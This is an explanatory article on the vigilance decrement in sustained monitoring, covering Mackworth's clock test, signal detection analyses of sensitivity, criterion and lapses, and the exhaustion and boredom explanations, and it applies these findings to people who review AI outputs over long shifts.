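# Vigilance Decrement in Sustained Review Shifts

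## What is the vigilance decrement, and how was it found?

The vigilance decrement is the tendency for people to become slower or less likely to detect rare events the longer they keep watch. Psychologists have measured it since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in factory inspectors, baggage screeners and others who check many ordinary items for the occasional one that matters. In laboratory tasks it often appears within the first half hour. It may also affect people who spend hours checking what AI systems write or propose to do, making them more likely to miss faults late in a session. Whether it does depends heavily on the kind of task, and the earliest evidence came from a task quite unlike reading.

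### The radar problem and the clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. According to the National Academies' review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators missed more and more blips as a watch went on, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard. The submarines they missed were free to attack Allied shipping. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, his practical aim was to find the best shift length for an airborne radar operator.

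A real patrol leaves no record of the blips that nobody saw, so Mackworth built a simulated display on which he knew when every signal came. Judi See describes the apparatus in *Vigilance* (2014), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories. A black pointer moved around a dial with no marks or numbers, taking one 0.3-inch step every second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead. This double jump was the signal, and the observer pressed a key on seeing it. The watch lasted two hours.

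Double jumps were rare and came without warning. Arrabito, Abel and Lam, in *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, give the schedule as 12 in each half hour, between 45 seconds and 10 minutes apart. A half hour holds 1,800 steps, so about one step in 150 was a signal on this schedule. Shalev instead gives 12 in 20 minutes.

According to the National Academies chapter, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. With 12 signals in each half hour, the average observer caught roughly one fewer double jump in the second half hour than in the first. A difference that small would be hard to tell from chance in one person's single watch, but Mackworth saw it because he averaged over many watches. He found a similar rise in misses when people listened for sounds, and that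 a rest or a telephone call could bring detection back up.

### How far other laboratories agreed

In 1963 the psychologists Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett plotted detection curves from three laboratories on one graph. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces it. The tasks all had about 30 signals an hour and a display on which the observer knew where to look. One group of observers fell from about 85 percent detection to about 75. Another fell from about 67 percent to a little over 50 in two hours, and the third from about 72 percent to a little over 50 in 80 minutes. Detection declined in all three groups, by about 10 to 20 percentage points, but the first group's final rate was still higher than the other two groups' starting rates.

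Such a fall looks larger when counted in misses than in detections. If detection drops from 85 to 75 percent, misses rise by two-thirds, from 15 to 25 percent. This may be why Shalev calls the clock-test decline drastic while other writers report it as 10 percent.

The best early attempt to estimate the typical size of the decrement is a US Navy-funded analysis by Warren Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*. He pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals from the previous two decades. The results showed a pattern only when he grouped the studies by how well people detected the signal near the start of the watch. Within those groups, detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by about 35 minutes. A considerable number of studies showed much larger losses, and about as many showed losses under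 10 points. The largest losses came from tasks in which people had to follow a moving object with their eyes, especially a continuously sweeping clock hand that briefly paused. Teichner attributed the extra loss in these tasks to eye fatigue.

These figures deserve some caution. Teichner himself wrote that the decline was "more presumed than established". Most studies had given people little practice, few had measured how well they detected the signal before the watch began, and many had reported results in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, too long to show the part of the curve that changes fastest. Because he lacked proper starting levels, he used the highest detection rate each study reported in its first 30 minutes. This probably inflates the average loss a little, because the rates that follow one picked for being high will tend to be lower. He also drew the curves by eye. Later reviews, including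 the National Academies chapter and See's, give much the same timing, but they cite a 1974 publication by Teichner for it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Some early experiments did not fit the pattern. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. *The vigilance decrement* notes that Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found no fall in detections in one of the first papers to apply statistical decision theory to the problem. Other researchers timed responses instead of counting them. In a 1958 experiment by McCormack, people responded more slowly to targets as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, and an interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again. Slower responses and missed signals seem to go together, which is why the definition of the decrement includes both.

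### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A target is an event the observer is supposed to report, such as a double jump on Mackworth's dial or a faulty answer in a queue of AI outputs. The event rate is the number of items per minute, counting both targets and non-targets. Prevalence is the share of items that are targets. If a reviewer checks 240 AI outputs in two hours and 12 are faulty, the event rate is 2 per minute and the prevalence is 5 percent. The invented counts below show how the reviewer might judge these outputs.

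| | Faulty (target) | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports it | 9 hits | 6 false alarms | 15 |
| Reviewer passes it | 3 misses | 222 correct passes | 225 |
| Total | 12 | 228 | 240 |

The hit rate is 9 out of 12, or 75 percent, so the miss probability is 25 percent. A false alarm is an acceptable item that the reviewer reports as faulty, and the false alarm rate here is 6 out of 228, or 2.6 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare. This reviewer judges 96 percent of the items correctly, but someone who approved all 240 without reading them would be correct on 95 percent.

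Researchers also need the false alarm rate to interpret a drop in hits. The observer may be telling targets from non-targets less well (lower sensitivity) or demanding more evidence before reporting (a higher criterion), and researchers cannot distinguish the two from the hit rate alone.

The clock test had an event rate of 60 per minute and a prevalence of about 0.7 percent, which is low even for a laboratory study. According to Grier and colleagues (2003), targets typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events in laboratory studies and may be rarer still in real work. Event rate also strongly affects detection. When items come faster, people detect fewer targets, and their detection tends to fall more steeply over the watch. The National Academies chapter cites several experiments in which a faster rate lowered performance even with prevalence held constant. Its examples of a slow and a faster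 laboratory schedule are 5 and 30 events per minute, compared with 60 in the clock test.

### Three clocks

"Late in the shift" can mean at least three things. Time on task is the minutes of continuous work since the last break, and the vigilance decrement is defined only by this measure. Hours on duty are counted from the start of the shift, regardless of breaks. Hours awake are counted from the end of the last sleep, and their effect is linked to the time of day, since people are less alert at night.

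Time on task, time on duty and time awake can differ widely. At 9 p.m., a reviewer who woke at 6 a.m., started work at 2 p.m. and returned from a break at 8:40 p.m. has been on task for 20 minutes, on duty for seven hours and awake for fifteen. Military work widens these differences. Arrabito and colleagues report that sonar watches typically last 2 to 3 hours on helicopters and 8 to 12 hours on ships, with rest periods only when operations allow.

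According to See, Pigeau and colleagues (1995) inserted simulated aircraft into the live air picture at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, so that they knew which tracks operators should have found. They found no effect of time on task across all shifts combined. A decline appeared only among operators on the midnight shift, from midnight to seven in the morning. See calls this entirely consistent with the laboratory findings. That seems generous, because the clock test would lead one to expect a decline on every shift. A more natural reading is that time on task impaired performance only in combination with the hour of the night. Arrabito and colleagues cite the same study simply as an example of declining vigilance, so a reader who met it only there would miss the role of the time of night.

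Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013), also in See's review, put thirty ships' bridge officers in a realistic simulator for eight days, with four hours on watch and eight hours off. They gave the officers a vigilance test at the start and end of each watch. On every watch, reactions were slower and lapses more frequent at the end. But by then the officers had been working longer, on duty longer and awake longer, so we can't tell from comparing the two tests which of these caused the decline.

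### A review shift beside the clock test

A person who checks the output of AI systems may review drafted replies to customers, summaries shown beside their source documents, or actions proposed by an AI agent, such as deleting files or sending a payment. The reviewer compares each item with the request or the rules, then approves or reports it. Most items are acceptable, so after an hour the reviewer may have approved dozens in a row.

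According to See, researchers have taken four features of Mackworth's clock test as the marks of a vigilance task. First, the work is continuous and lasts at least half an hour. Second, the signals are weak, though clear enough to someone expecting them. Third, they come rarely and without warning. Fourth, nothing the observer does affects when they appear. A review shift plainly has the first and third features. It has the second when the reviewer would recognise the fault if told to look for it. The fourth holds for a queue of finished texts but less well for an agent that tries something else after a refusal.

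The differences are at least as important:

- The item stays in view. A double jump was over in a moment, and an observer who glanced away had lost it for good. Viewing time matters a great deal in the laboratory. In one set of data on the sweeping clock hand that Teichner replotted, losses over the watch were very large when the pause was brief, while pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds kept detection mostly near the normal range. The National Academies chapter puts the limit of the benefit at about four seconds, and a reviewer usually has far longer than that. A short lapse of attention need not cost a reviewer the target, provided that the reviewer goes back and reads the item properly.
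- The reviewer sets the pace. Mackworth's pointer moved every second whether or not anyone was ready. In self-paced work a tiring person can slow down to protect accuracy, or speed up and skim, so a decline may show in reading time before it shows in misses.
- Every item needs a response. In the clock test people pressed a key only for a target, so an observer who had stopped attending looked the same as one who was watching and saw nothing. A reviewer who stops attending either holds up the queue or approves items unread.
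- Judging takes thought. The double jump was a matter of seeing. A reviewer may have to follow an argument, check a figure or work out what a command would do.

It is unclear whether the last difference makes the decline larger or smaller. In experiments by Adams and his associates, people watched complex displays with 6 to 36 possible signal sources for several hours and showed little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Later work by Loeb and colleagues suggested that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns. Rich material does not prevent the decline by itself either. Head and Helton (2012) used varied pictures of forests and cities instead of simple shapes, and their observers still detected fewer targets and responded more slowly over time. None of these tasks involved reading and reasoning at the reader's own pace,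 so the clock-test figure of 10 percent in half an hour is a reason to measure reviewers' performance but a poor estimate of the result.

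## Does a tiring observer see less, or report less?

A fall in hits late in a watch may come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion. The difference matters because a reviewer who notices faults but lets them pass needs different help from one who no longer notices them. Since about 1963, vigilance researchers have tried to separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets put forward in 1954, but they still disagree about the answer.

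### How signal detection theory works

Suppose every item leaves the reviewer with an impression somewhere on a scale from clearly fine to clearly faulty. Faulty items usually land higher on the scale than acceptable ones. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley attribute the variation in impressions partly to differences between items (external noise) and partly to inconsistency in the observer's own perception and judgement (internal noise). The impressions therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for acceptable items and one for faulty items.

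The reviewer sets a cutoff on the scale and reports everything above it. The hit rate is the part of the faulty curve above the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the part of the acceptable curve above it. If the reviewer raises the cutoff, both rates fall. If the curves move closer together, the reviewer must accept more misses, more false alarms, or both.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

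d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The observer leans neither way when c is zero and leans towards passing items when c is positive. Both formulas assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide.

### Three ways to lose ten points

A hypothetical fresh reviewer catches 90 percent of faults and raises false alarms on 5 percent of acceptable items. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is about 2.93 and c is about 0.18. An hour later, the hit rate has fallen to 80 percent. The table shows three possible causes, with counts for 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty. In the last row, the reviewer has lapses of attention on one item in nine and approves those items unread.

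| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 | 45 | 48 |
| Stricter criterion only | 80% | 1.9% | 2.93 | 0.62 | 40 | 18 |
| Lower sensitivity | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 40 | 48 |
| Lapses only | 80% | 4.4% | 2.54 | 0.43 | 40 | 42 |

The number of faults caught is the same in all three cases. A stricter criterion is easy to identify because false alarms drop from 48 to 18. Lower sensitivity and lapses are much harder to tell apart. The lapsing reviewer judges as well as ever when actually reading, but the formula gives a lower d′ because it counts every response as a judgement of the item. The criterion measure, c, can also change when the reviewer's willingness to report has not. In the lower-sensitivity row, c rises from 0.18 to 0.40 although the reviewer is as willing as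 before to report an acceptable item. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which has moved as the curves have come closer together.

The remedy depends on whether reviewers see less or report less. If their criterion for reporting a fault has become stricter, they can still recognise faults, and it should help to tell them how many to expect, how serious a miss is and which faults they have let through. Norman Mackworth's early experiments give this some support. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he found that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

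A reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen to a d′ of 2.49 could get back to 90 percent hits by reporting more items, but would then wrongly flag about 11 percent of the acceptable ones, or 108 instead of 48. It would be better to slow the pace or make the faults easier to recognise, for example by showing the source passage beside each claim. A reviewer who isn't reading needs a break, or a task that makes it hard to approve an item unread, because neither clearer items nor a looser criterion will help much.

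### The dispute begins

Two papers in 1963 applied the theory to vigilance and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and concluded that time on task made the criterion stricter. Their evidence was awkward because hits had not fallen in their experiments. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved continuously except for occasional pauses, and found that d′ fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, in which the observer has to say which of several periods contained the signal. Reluctance to report can't explain that result, because the observer always has to choose a period.

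In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the target was a slightly brighter flash. People answered yes or no to every flash and marked whether they were sure. Again d′ showed no sign of falling. The researchers suggested that sensitivity falls only in tasks that strain the senses. *The vigilance decrement* rejects this explanation, because Mackworth and Taylor had found the loss of sensitivity in easy and hard versions alike, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range of difficulty.

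In Jane Mackworth's later experiments, observers watched for brighter flashes in a series, and their sensitivity (d′) fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared the continuous clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used in the 1940s, and d′ fell only with the continuous clock. The decline he found, the best known in the field, may therefore not have been a loss of sensitivity.

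In 1977 Swets reviewed some 30 further applications of the theory, about half of them industrial. Observers' criteria consistently became stricter. Sensitivity was unlikely to fall in a typical task, but where the loss was statistically significant, it was about 20 percent of d′. For the fresh reviewer in the table, a loss of that size would cut hits from 90 to 76 percent if false alarms stayed at 5 percent.

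### Parasuraman's taxonomy

Raja Parasuraman proposed a rule for when sensitivity falls. He and Davies had sorted earlier studies by the kind of task, and two features seemed to matter, the event rate and whether the observer could make the comparison from what was present (a simultaneous task) or had to compare each item with a standard held in memory (a successive task). Sensitivity fell only in tasks that were both fast and successive. Swets defined "fast" as at least 24 events a minute (one every 2.5 seconds).

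In 1979 Parasuraman tested the rule with sounds, presented at 15 or 30 a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, the sounds were bursts of noise, and the target was a burst with a tone inside it. In the successive task, the sounds were tones, and the target was a slightly louder tone, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. They rated their confidence after every sound, which gives a more reliable estimate of d′ than a plain yes or no. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, almost certainly because listeners adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the successive task at the faster rate.

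The cause may be similarity between targets and non-targets rather than memory. *The vigilance decrement* points out that the louder tone closely resembled the ordinary tones, whereas the tone inside the noise did not resemble plain noise. The brain responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, and this could also weaken its response to a nearly identical target.

On either reading, the taxonomy predicts little loss of sensitivity for someone who reviews two AI outputs a minute, even when the rules have to be remembered. But it isn't clear what counts as an event when the item is a page of text. If each sentence counts, the reviewer may face perhaps fifteen events a minute, which is not far below the boundary.

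### The 1995 meta-analysis

Judi See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each watch. According to *The vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The mean effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55, with one outlier near 5. See's team concluded that sensitivity loss was much more common than researchers had believed and was not confined to fast successive tasks.

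The figure of 0.73 is the fall in sensitivity divided by the square root of the error term for the effect of time. That error term leaves out stable differences between people. Psychologists more often divide by the full spread of scores, which would probably make the effect look smaller. The figure also can't be converted into a number of missed targets.

See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, in which the target differs physically from other items, from cognitive tasks, which use symbols such as letters and digits. As the event rate rose from 5 to 60 a minute, the predicted loss rose from near zero to about 1.0 for successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 for simultaneous cognitive tasks. For simultaneous sensory tasks and successive cognitive tasks, a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted loss.

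Checking a summary against a source document on the same screen is a simultaneous cognitive task, so this model predicts almost no loss of sensitivity at a slow pace. But it may match the other tasks in that category in name only, since very little in the meta-analysis seems to resemble reading and reasoning. In one of the cognitive studies, people searched for the digit zero among blurred digits. Gyles and colleagues object that performance in tasks like this may be limited by eyesight rather than by the handling of meaning.

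### False alarms near zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but in many modern vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms. As the criterion becomes stricter, hits fall while false alarms barely can, so measured sensitivity appears to drop.

Suppose an observer has a d′ of 4 and catches 90 percent of targets. The false alarm rate is then about 0.33 percent, so in a block with 90 non-targets, about three in four such observers would make no false alarms. If only the criterion changes, becoming strict enough to lower hits to 70 percent, the true false alarm rate drops to about 0.03 percent, but the observed count is usually zero both before and after. Hits therefore fall while false alarms appear unchanged, which is the same pattern that lost sensitivity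 produces.

To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues needed a task that produced many false alarms. They showed people single words online and asked them to respond to four-legged animals, such as "cougar". For one group, all the remaining words were ordinary objects. A second group also saw lures, which were animals without four legs, such as "lobster". *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) reports that each of the five blocks had 100 words, including 10 targets and, for the second group, 10 lures. A word stayed up for 0.2 seconds and the next came 1.1 seconds later. When the calculation included all the words, sensitivity appeared to fall and the criterion became stricter in both groups. When it included only targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

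Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied with several objections in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Lures create three classes of item instead of two, which in their view gives the observer two criteria, one between objects and lures and one between lures and targets. The 80 ordinary words in each block could still tire the observer even if the analysis ignored them. The task lasted only 12 minutes, and people did it online in uncontrolled conditions. If false alarms are too rare for a sound estimate of sensitivity, they are also too rare for a sound estimate of the criterion.

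The objection about the criterion estimate is a good one, because a false alarm count of zero can't show either that the criterion moved or that sensitivity fell. The argument about two criteria seems weaker, because people in the experiment only had to decide whether to respond, and a single cutoff is enough for that.

The critics then repeated the experiment in their own laboratory with 130 students. Claypoole and colleagues found that hits fell over time, responses slowed and the criterion became stricter, much as Thomson's group had reported. The decline in hits was less steady than in the online study, and in the lure group hits partly recovered after the third block. Sensitivity rose, whether measured by d′, by the alternative measure A′ or by the version that used only lures and targets. The students may have improved with practice, but the result still did not support the critics'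 case for sensitivity loss.

Two other results favour Thomson and colleagues. *The vigilance decrement* reports that in a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021), sensitivity fell only among participants whose false alarm rate was near zero at the start. It also describes simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles (2021), in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. In older studies that relied on A′, the apparent loss of sensitivity may therefore have been caution. This makes the 1995 meta-analysis's average of 0.73 hard to trust, but it can't invalidate the whole analysis, because Fraulini and colleagues note that the decline also appears in studies using d′.

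### Lapses enter the argument

In 1963, Jerison and Pickett raised another possibility, that the observer sometimes stops attending to the display. As the table above shows, these lapses can look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. A yes-or-no task yields only a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and researchers can't work out sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses from two numbers.

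McCarley and Yamani (2021) got around this by varying signal strength. Their method plots the share of "yes" responses against signal strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. For a reviewer, the horizontal axis might run from very subtle faults to blatant ones. A stricter criterion moves the curve to the right, so the reviewer passes more borderline faults but still catches the blatant ones. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive reviewer misses even a blatant fault. "Yes" guesses during lapses raise the bottom.

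A comparison of the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults showed all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. This seemed to confirm, by a method that did not depend on a handful of false alarms, that observers do lose sensitivity.

In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (2022), Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. They judged the direction of arrows and pressed another key if the middle arrow sat slightly too high or too low. An earlier analysis had found a fall in sensitivity, but when the model included lapses, the evidence pointed to lapses instead.

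Later work has mostly agreed. In an online experiment, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani found changes in bias, lapse rate and guess rate (*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, 2023). *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported a preregistered replication in which criterion shifts and lapses accounted for most of the decline. McCarley and Yamani worked on both studies, so the replication is not an independent check.

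The strongest evidence against sensitivity loss comes from the preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small dots against moving visual noise, 40 times a minute, in conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The analysis found decisive evidence against such a loss and equally decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer "yes" guesses. The preprint also attributes an earlier report of sensitivity loss to a badly specified statistical model.

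Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, conclude that only changes in the criterion and in lapses have proved robust in studies of this kind. Two of them also worked on the 2022 reanalysis, so their conclusion adds little independent evidence. *The vigilance decrement* argues more cautiously that rejecting sensitivity loss in every situation is unwarranted. That seems right for fast tasks at the limits of the senses, such as the continuous clock, where the forced-choice result is still hard to explain without a loss of sensitivity. For other tasks, a stricter criterion and lapses now look like the better first guess.

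### A task closer to judgement

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which people judge what something looks or sounds like. Gyles and colleagues designed a task that was hard because of the thinking it required. Participants played a cybersecurity officer and saw four three-digit readings at a time. Readings averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, but they overlapped so much that no single reading could show whether activity was malicious. A new set appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, and one set in five was malicious.

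Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, and the data were compatible with no fall. The criterion hardly changed, but the estimated lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 percent, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. Their estimates of the average became more accurate, which partly offset the harm.

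The increase in lapses was too small to matter much in any case. Two or three extra lapses per hundred items can't lower the hit rate by more than two or three percentage points, even if every one becomes a miss. The result is mildly encouraging for people who review AI output, but twelve minutes is a short test, and reviewing a document takes much longer than a second and a half.

### Why rare targets go unreported from the start

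Observers can miss many rare targets before they have had time to tire. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. Signal detection theory offers a simple explanation. When nearly all items are acceptable, a doubtful one probably is too, so an observer trying to minimize errors should demand strong evidence before reporting it.

If p is the prevalence of faulty items, and a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′. For the fresh reviewer, whose d′ is 2.93, the best criterion is zero when half the items are faulty, and the reviewer misses about 7 percent of faults. If prevalence falls to 5 percent while the reviewer stays equally fresh and skilled, the best criterion rises to about 1.0 and the reviewer misses 32 percent of faults. At 1 percent prevalence, the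 same reviewer misses 54 percent.

A miss is often much worse than a false alarm. At 5 percent prevalence there are 19 acceptable items for every faulty one, so if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to zero. A reviewer who aims for overall accuracy will therefore miss far more faulty items than the organisation would want, and may never realise it.

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed how strongly prevalence affects real observers. People saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. Targets made up between 2 and 36 percent of the rows, depending on the group. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common, so people were setting a lower criterion. (The text of *The vigilance decrement* reverses the direction of this shift.) The criterion rose over time, more so when targets were rare,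 but this change was small compared with the effect of prevalence. Averaged over the groups, time on task had no effect on d′.

### Craig's probability matching

An observer who does not know the prevalence has to learn it while doing the task. Craig proposed in 1978 that this learning accounts for much of the vigilance decrement. People start out expecting too many targets, often because practice sessions contain more of them than the real task does. They then make fewer reports until the number roughly matches the number of targets, a pattern known as probability matching. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea. The ratio of reports to targets tended to start above 1 and fall towards 1.

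The reviewer in the table would fit this account. When fresh, the reviewer made about 93 reports for 50 faults, a ratio of 1.85. With the stricter criterion, the reviewer made about 58, a ratio of 1.15. The number of reports was then close to the number of faults, but this did not make the reports accurate, since 18 were false alarms and the reviewer missed 10 faults.

Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig himself saw probability matching as a by-product of poor training, which is not typical of vigilance tasks. Recovery after a break is a more serious problem, because the rest or telephone call that revived Norman Mackworth's observers seems unlikely to make someone forget how rare the targets are. Learning may explain part of the early decline in a new observer, but something else must account for the part that a rest removes.

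Craig's proposal implies that an experienced reviewer will miss many faults from the first item and get little worse during the shift, because after months on the same queue they already know roughly how often faults turn up. That expectation becomes a danger when the fault rate changes. If an update to an AI system doubles its errors, a reviewer used to the old rate will at first report too few. Without feedback, they can learn the new rate only from the faults they notice, so each fault they pass leads them to underestimate it.

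## Is the decline caused by exhaustion, boredom or saving effort?

A stricter criterion and more frequent lapses describe how observers come to miss targets, but not why this happens after twenty or thirty minutes rather than at the start. The reason matters to anyone who manages reviewers, because the two oldest explanations imply opposite remedies. Making the work easier should help if it exhausts people but do harm if it bores them. Some psychologists reject both explanations and think observers remain able to do the task but gradually stop finding it worth the effort.

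### Resource depletion

According to Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, most active vigilance researchers favour resource depletion. The account has four steps:

1. Telling targets from non-targets takes mental capacity, which researchers call resources, and a person has only a limited amount.
2. Because a target may come at any time, the observer has to inspect every item and can't let up.
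3. The observer therefore uses capacity faster than it recovers.
4. Later items get less capacity, so the observer misses more targets or responds more slowly.

If this account is right, performance should decline faster on more demanding tasks, and finding no such difference would be evidence against it.

The best-known statement of the exhaustion explanation is *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008). Observers rate the mental workload of keeping watch as high, and higher still when researchers make the task more demanding. They also finish a watch more distressed and less engaged than they began it, especially after a difficult task. Warm and his colleagues were arguing against the older view that keeping watch takes little effort and lets people grow drowsy.

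Some of the best evidence for the exhaustion account is that detection tends to fall more steeply at high event rates. If each item uses up some capacity, a faster stream should drain the observer sooner. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, treat this steeper decline as a founding result for the theory. A lack of stimulation does not easily explain it, because a faster stream provides more stimulation. But a faster stream also leaves less time for each item, so a moment of inattention that would be harmless at a slow pace may cause the observer to miss a target. An increase in such moments could therefore produce the same result without any loss of capacity.

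The evidence from memory load is less consistent. Helton and Russell describe an experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman (2004), in which people did a spatial vigilance task while remembering either spatial or verbal material. Detection declined significantly only with the spatial material, as if both tasks drew on one specialised store. Helton and Russell's own earlier studies found a steeper decline with either kind of material. In their 2025 review, Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study that found no effect of memory load. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmond and colleagues with pairs of digits, in which the decline was steeper in the version that did not need memory, the opposite of what depletion predicts.

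### Underload

Early researchers blamed the decline on low arousal. Robertson, Manly and colleagues made this idea more precise in 1997. They reasoned that when item after item requires the same response, the response becomes routine and needs little attention. Attention then drifts from the task, and when a target finally appears, the observer gives the usual response. Other researchers later added that attention turns to the observer's own thoughts, rather than simply fading, and called this mind-wandering. On either version, a more engaging task should reduce the decline, and if it doesn't, monotony is probably not the cause.

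To encourage routine responding, Robertson's group reversed the usual instructions. Observers pressed a key for every ordinary item and held back when they saw a target. In this respect the task resembles a review shift more than the clock test does, because a reviewer who approves nearly every output also has to break a habit to report a fault. The group found that people who described themselves as absent-minded in daily life did worse on the task.

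The more direct evidence comes from thought sampling, in which researchers interrupt people during a task and ask whether their minds were on it. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of individual participants' data, found that people's minds wander more often the longer they spend on a task. This counts against the depletion account, which, according to Guidetti and colleagues, predicts that off-task thought will fall, presumably because daydreaming would draw on the same shrinking capacity.

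Thought sampling can't show which comes first, though. People may miss targets because their minds have wandered, or their minds may wander because they can no longer keep up the effort. Someone who has just noticed a miss may also be more inclined to report thinking of something else.

### Why would a boring task be tiring?

Underload doesn't easily explain why people find vigilance tasks tiring. If attention just slips away, they should finish feeling that the task took little effort. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* with 64 students who acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. An image of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, 20 times a minute, and one in twenty parts was damaged. Half of the students pressed a key for damaged parts, and the other half followed Robertson's reversed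 instructions and pressed it for good ones.

Mindlessness should have been worse in the reversed version, but detection fell less steeply there than in the standard one. Students in both versions rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of the scale and far above the ratings from a separate group who sorted playing cards. Those keeping watch also reported more distress and less engagement than the general population. Their thoughts about the task and how well they were doing it increased during the watch, from 0.2 standard deviations below the population average to nearly 0.6 above it. They were apparently worrying about their performance, so they were probably not doing the task mindlessly.

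The result is strong evidence against the idea that observers drift off without noticing, but weaker evidence for depletion. Only 16 students in each version filled in each questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the versions. The students also rated workload only once, at the end, and a single rating can't show whether the effort went into inspecting the parts or into resisting the urge to stop. Supporters of underload have used that distinction in their defence. According to Guidetti and colleagues, they argue that pulling oneself back from a mindless state takes effort. A dull task would then be tiring because the observer has to keep doing this. This is plausible, but it makes high workload ratings compatible with both accounts, so the ratings are of little help in choosing between them.

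### Has anyone measured the resource?

The depletion account is circular if the only evidence that resources have run low is the fall in detection it is meant to explain. Researchers therefore need a measure of those resources that does not depend on performance. Helton and Russell, who favour the account, admit that its supporters may not always have been clear about which resources they mean.

The most serious attempt at such a measure uses blood flow. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes a series of studies in which observers wore a headband with an ultrasound sensor that recorded how fast blood moved through the arteries supplying most of each half of the brain. In a 30-minute task with pairs of lines, blood flow slowed as detections fell. It was faster overall in people who compared each pair with a remembered length than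 in those who only compared the two lines with each other. It stayed level in a control group who looked at the same display with nothing to do, so just sitting in front of the screen was not enough to slow it.

Two other results in the series fit less well. In one study, people spent 40 minutes watching for aircraft on a collision course, and some heard a voice say "look" shortly before each target. When the warnings were completely reliable, detection did not decline, but blood flow stayed steady only on the right side of the brain, and only when the aircraft were faint. When the aircraft were easy to see, blood flow slowed whatever warnings people received, apparently even in those whose detection held steady. In another study, detection fell during a 12-minute task while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and colleagues suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for the change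 in blood flow to appear. If so, something else must have caused the early fall in detection.

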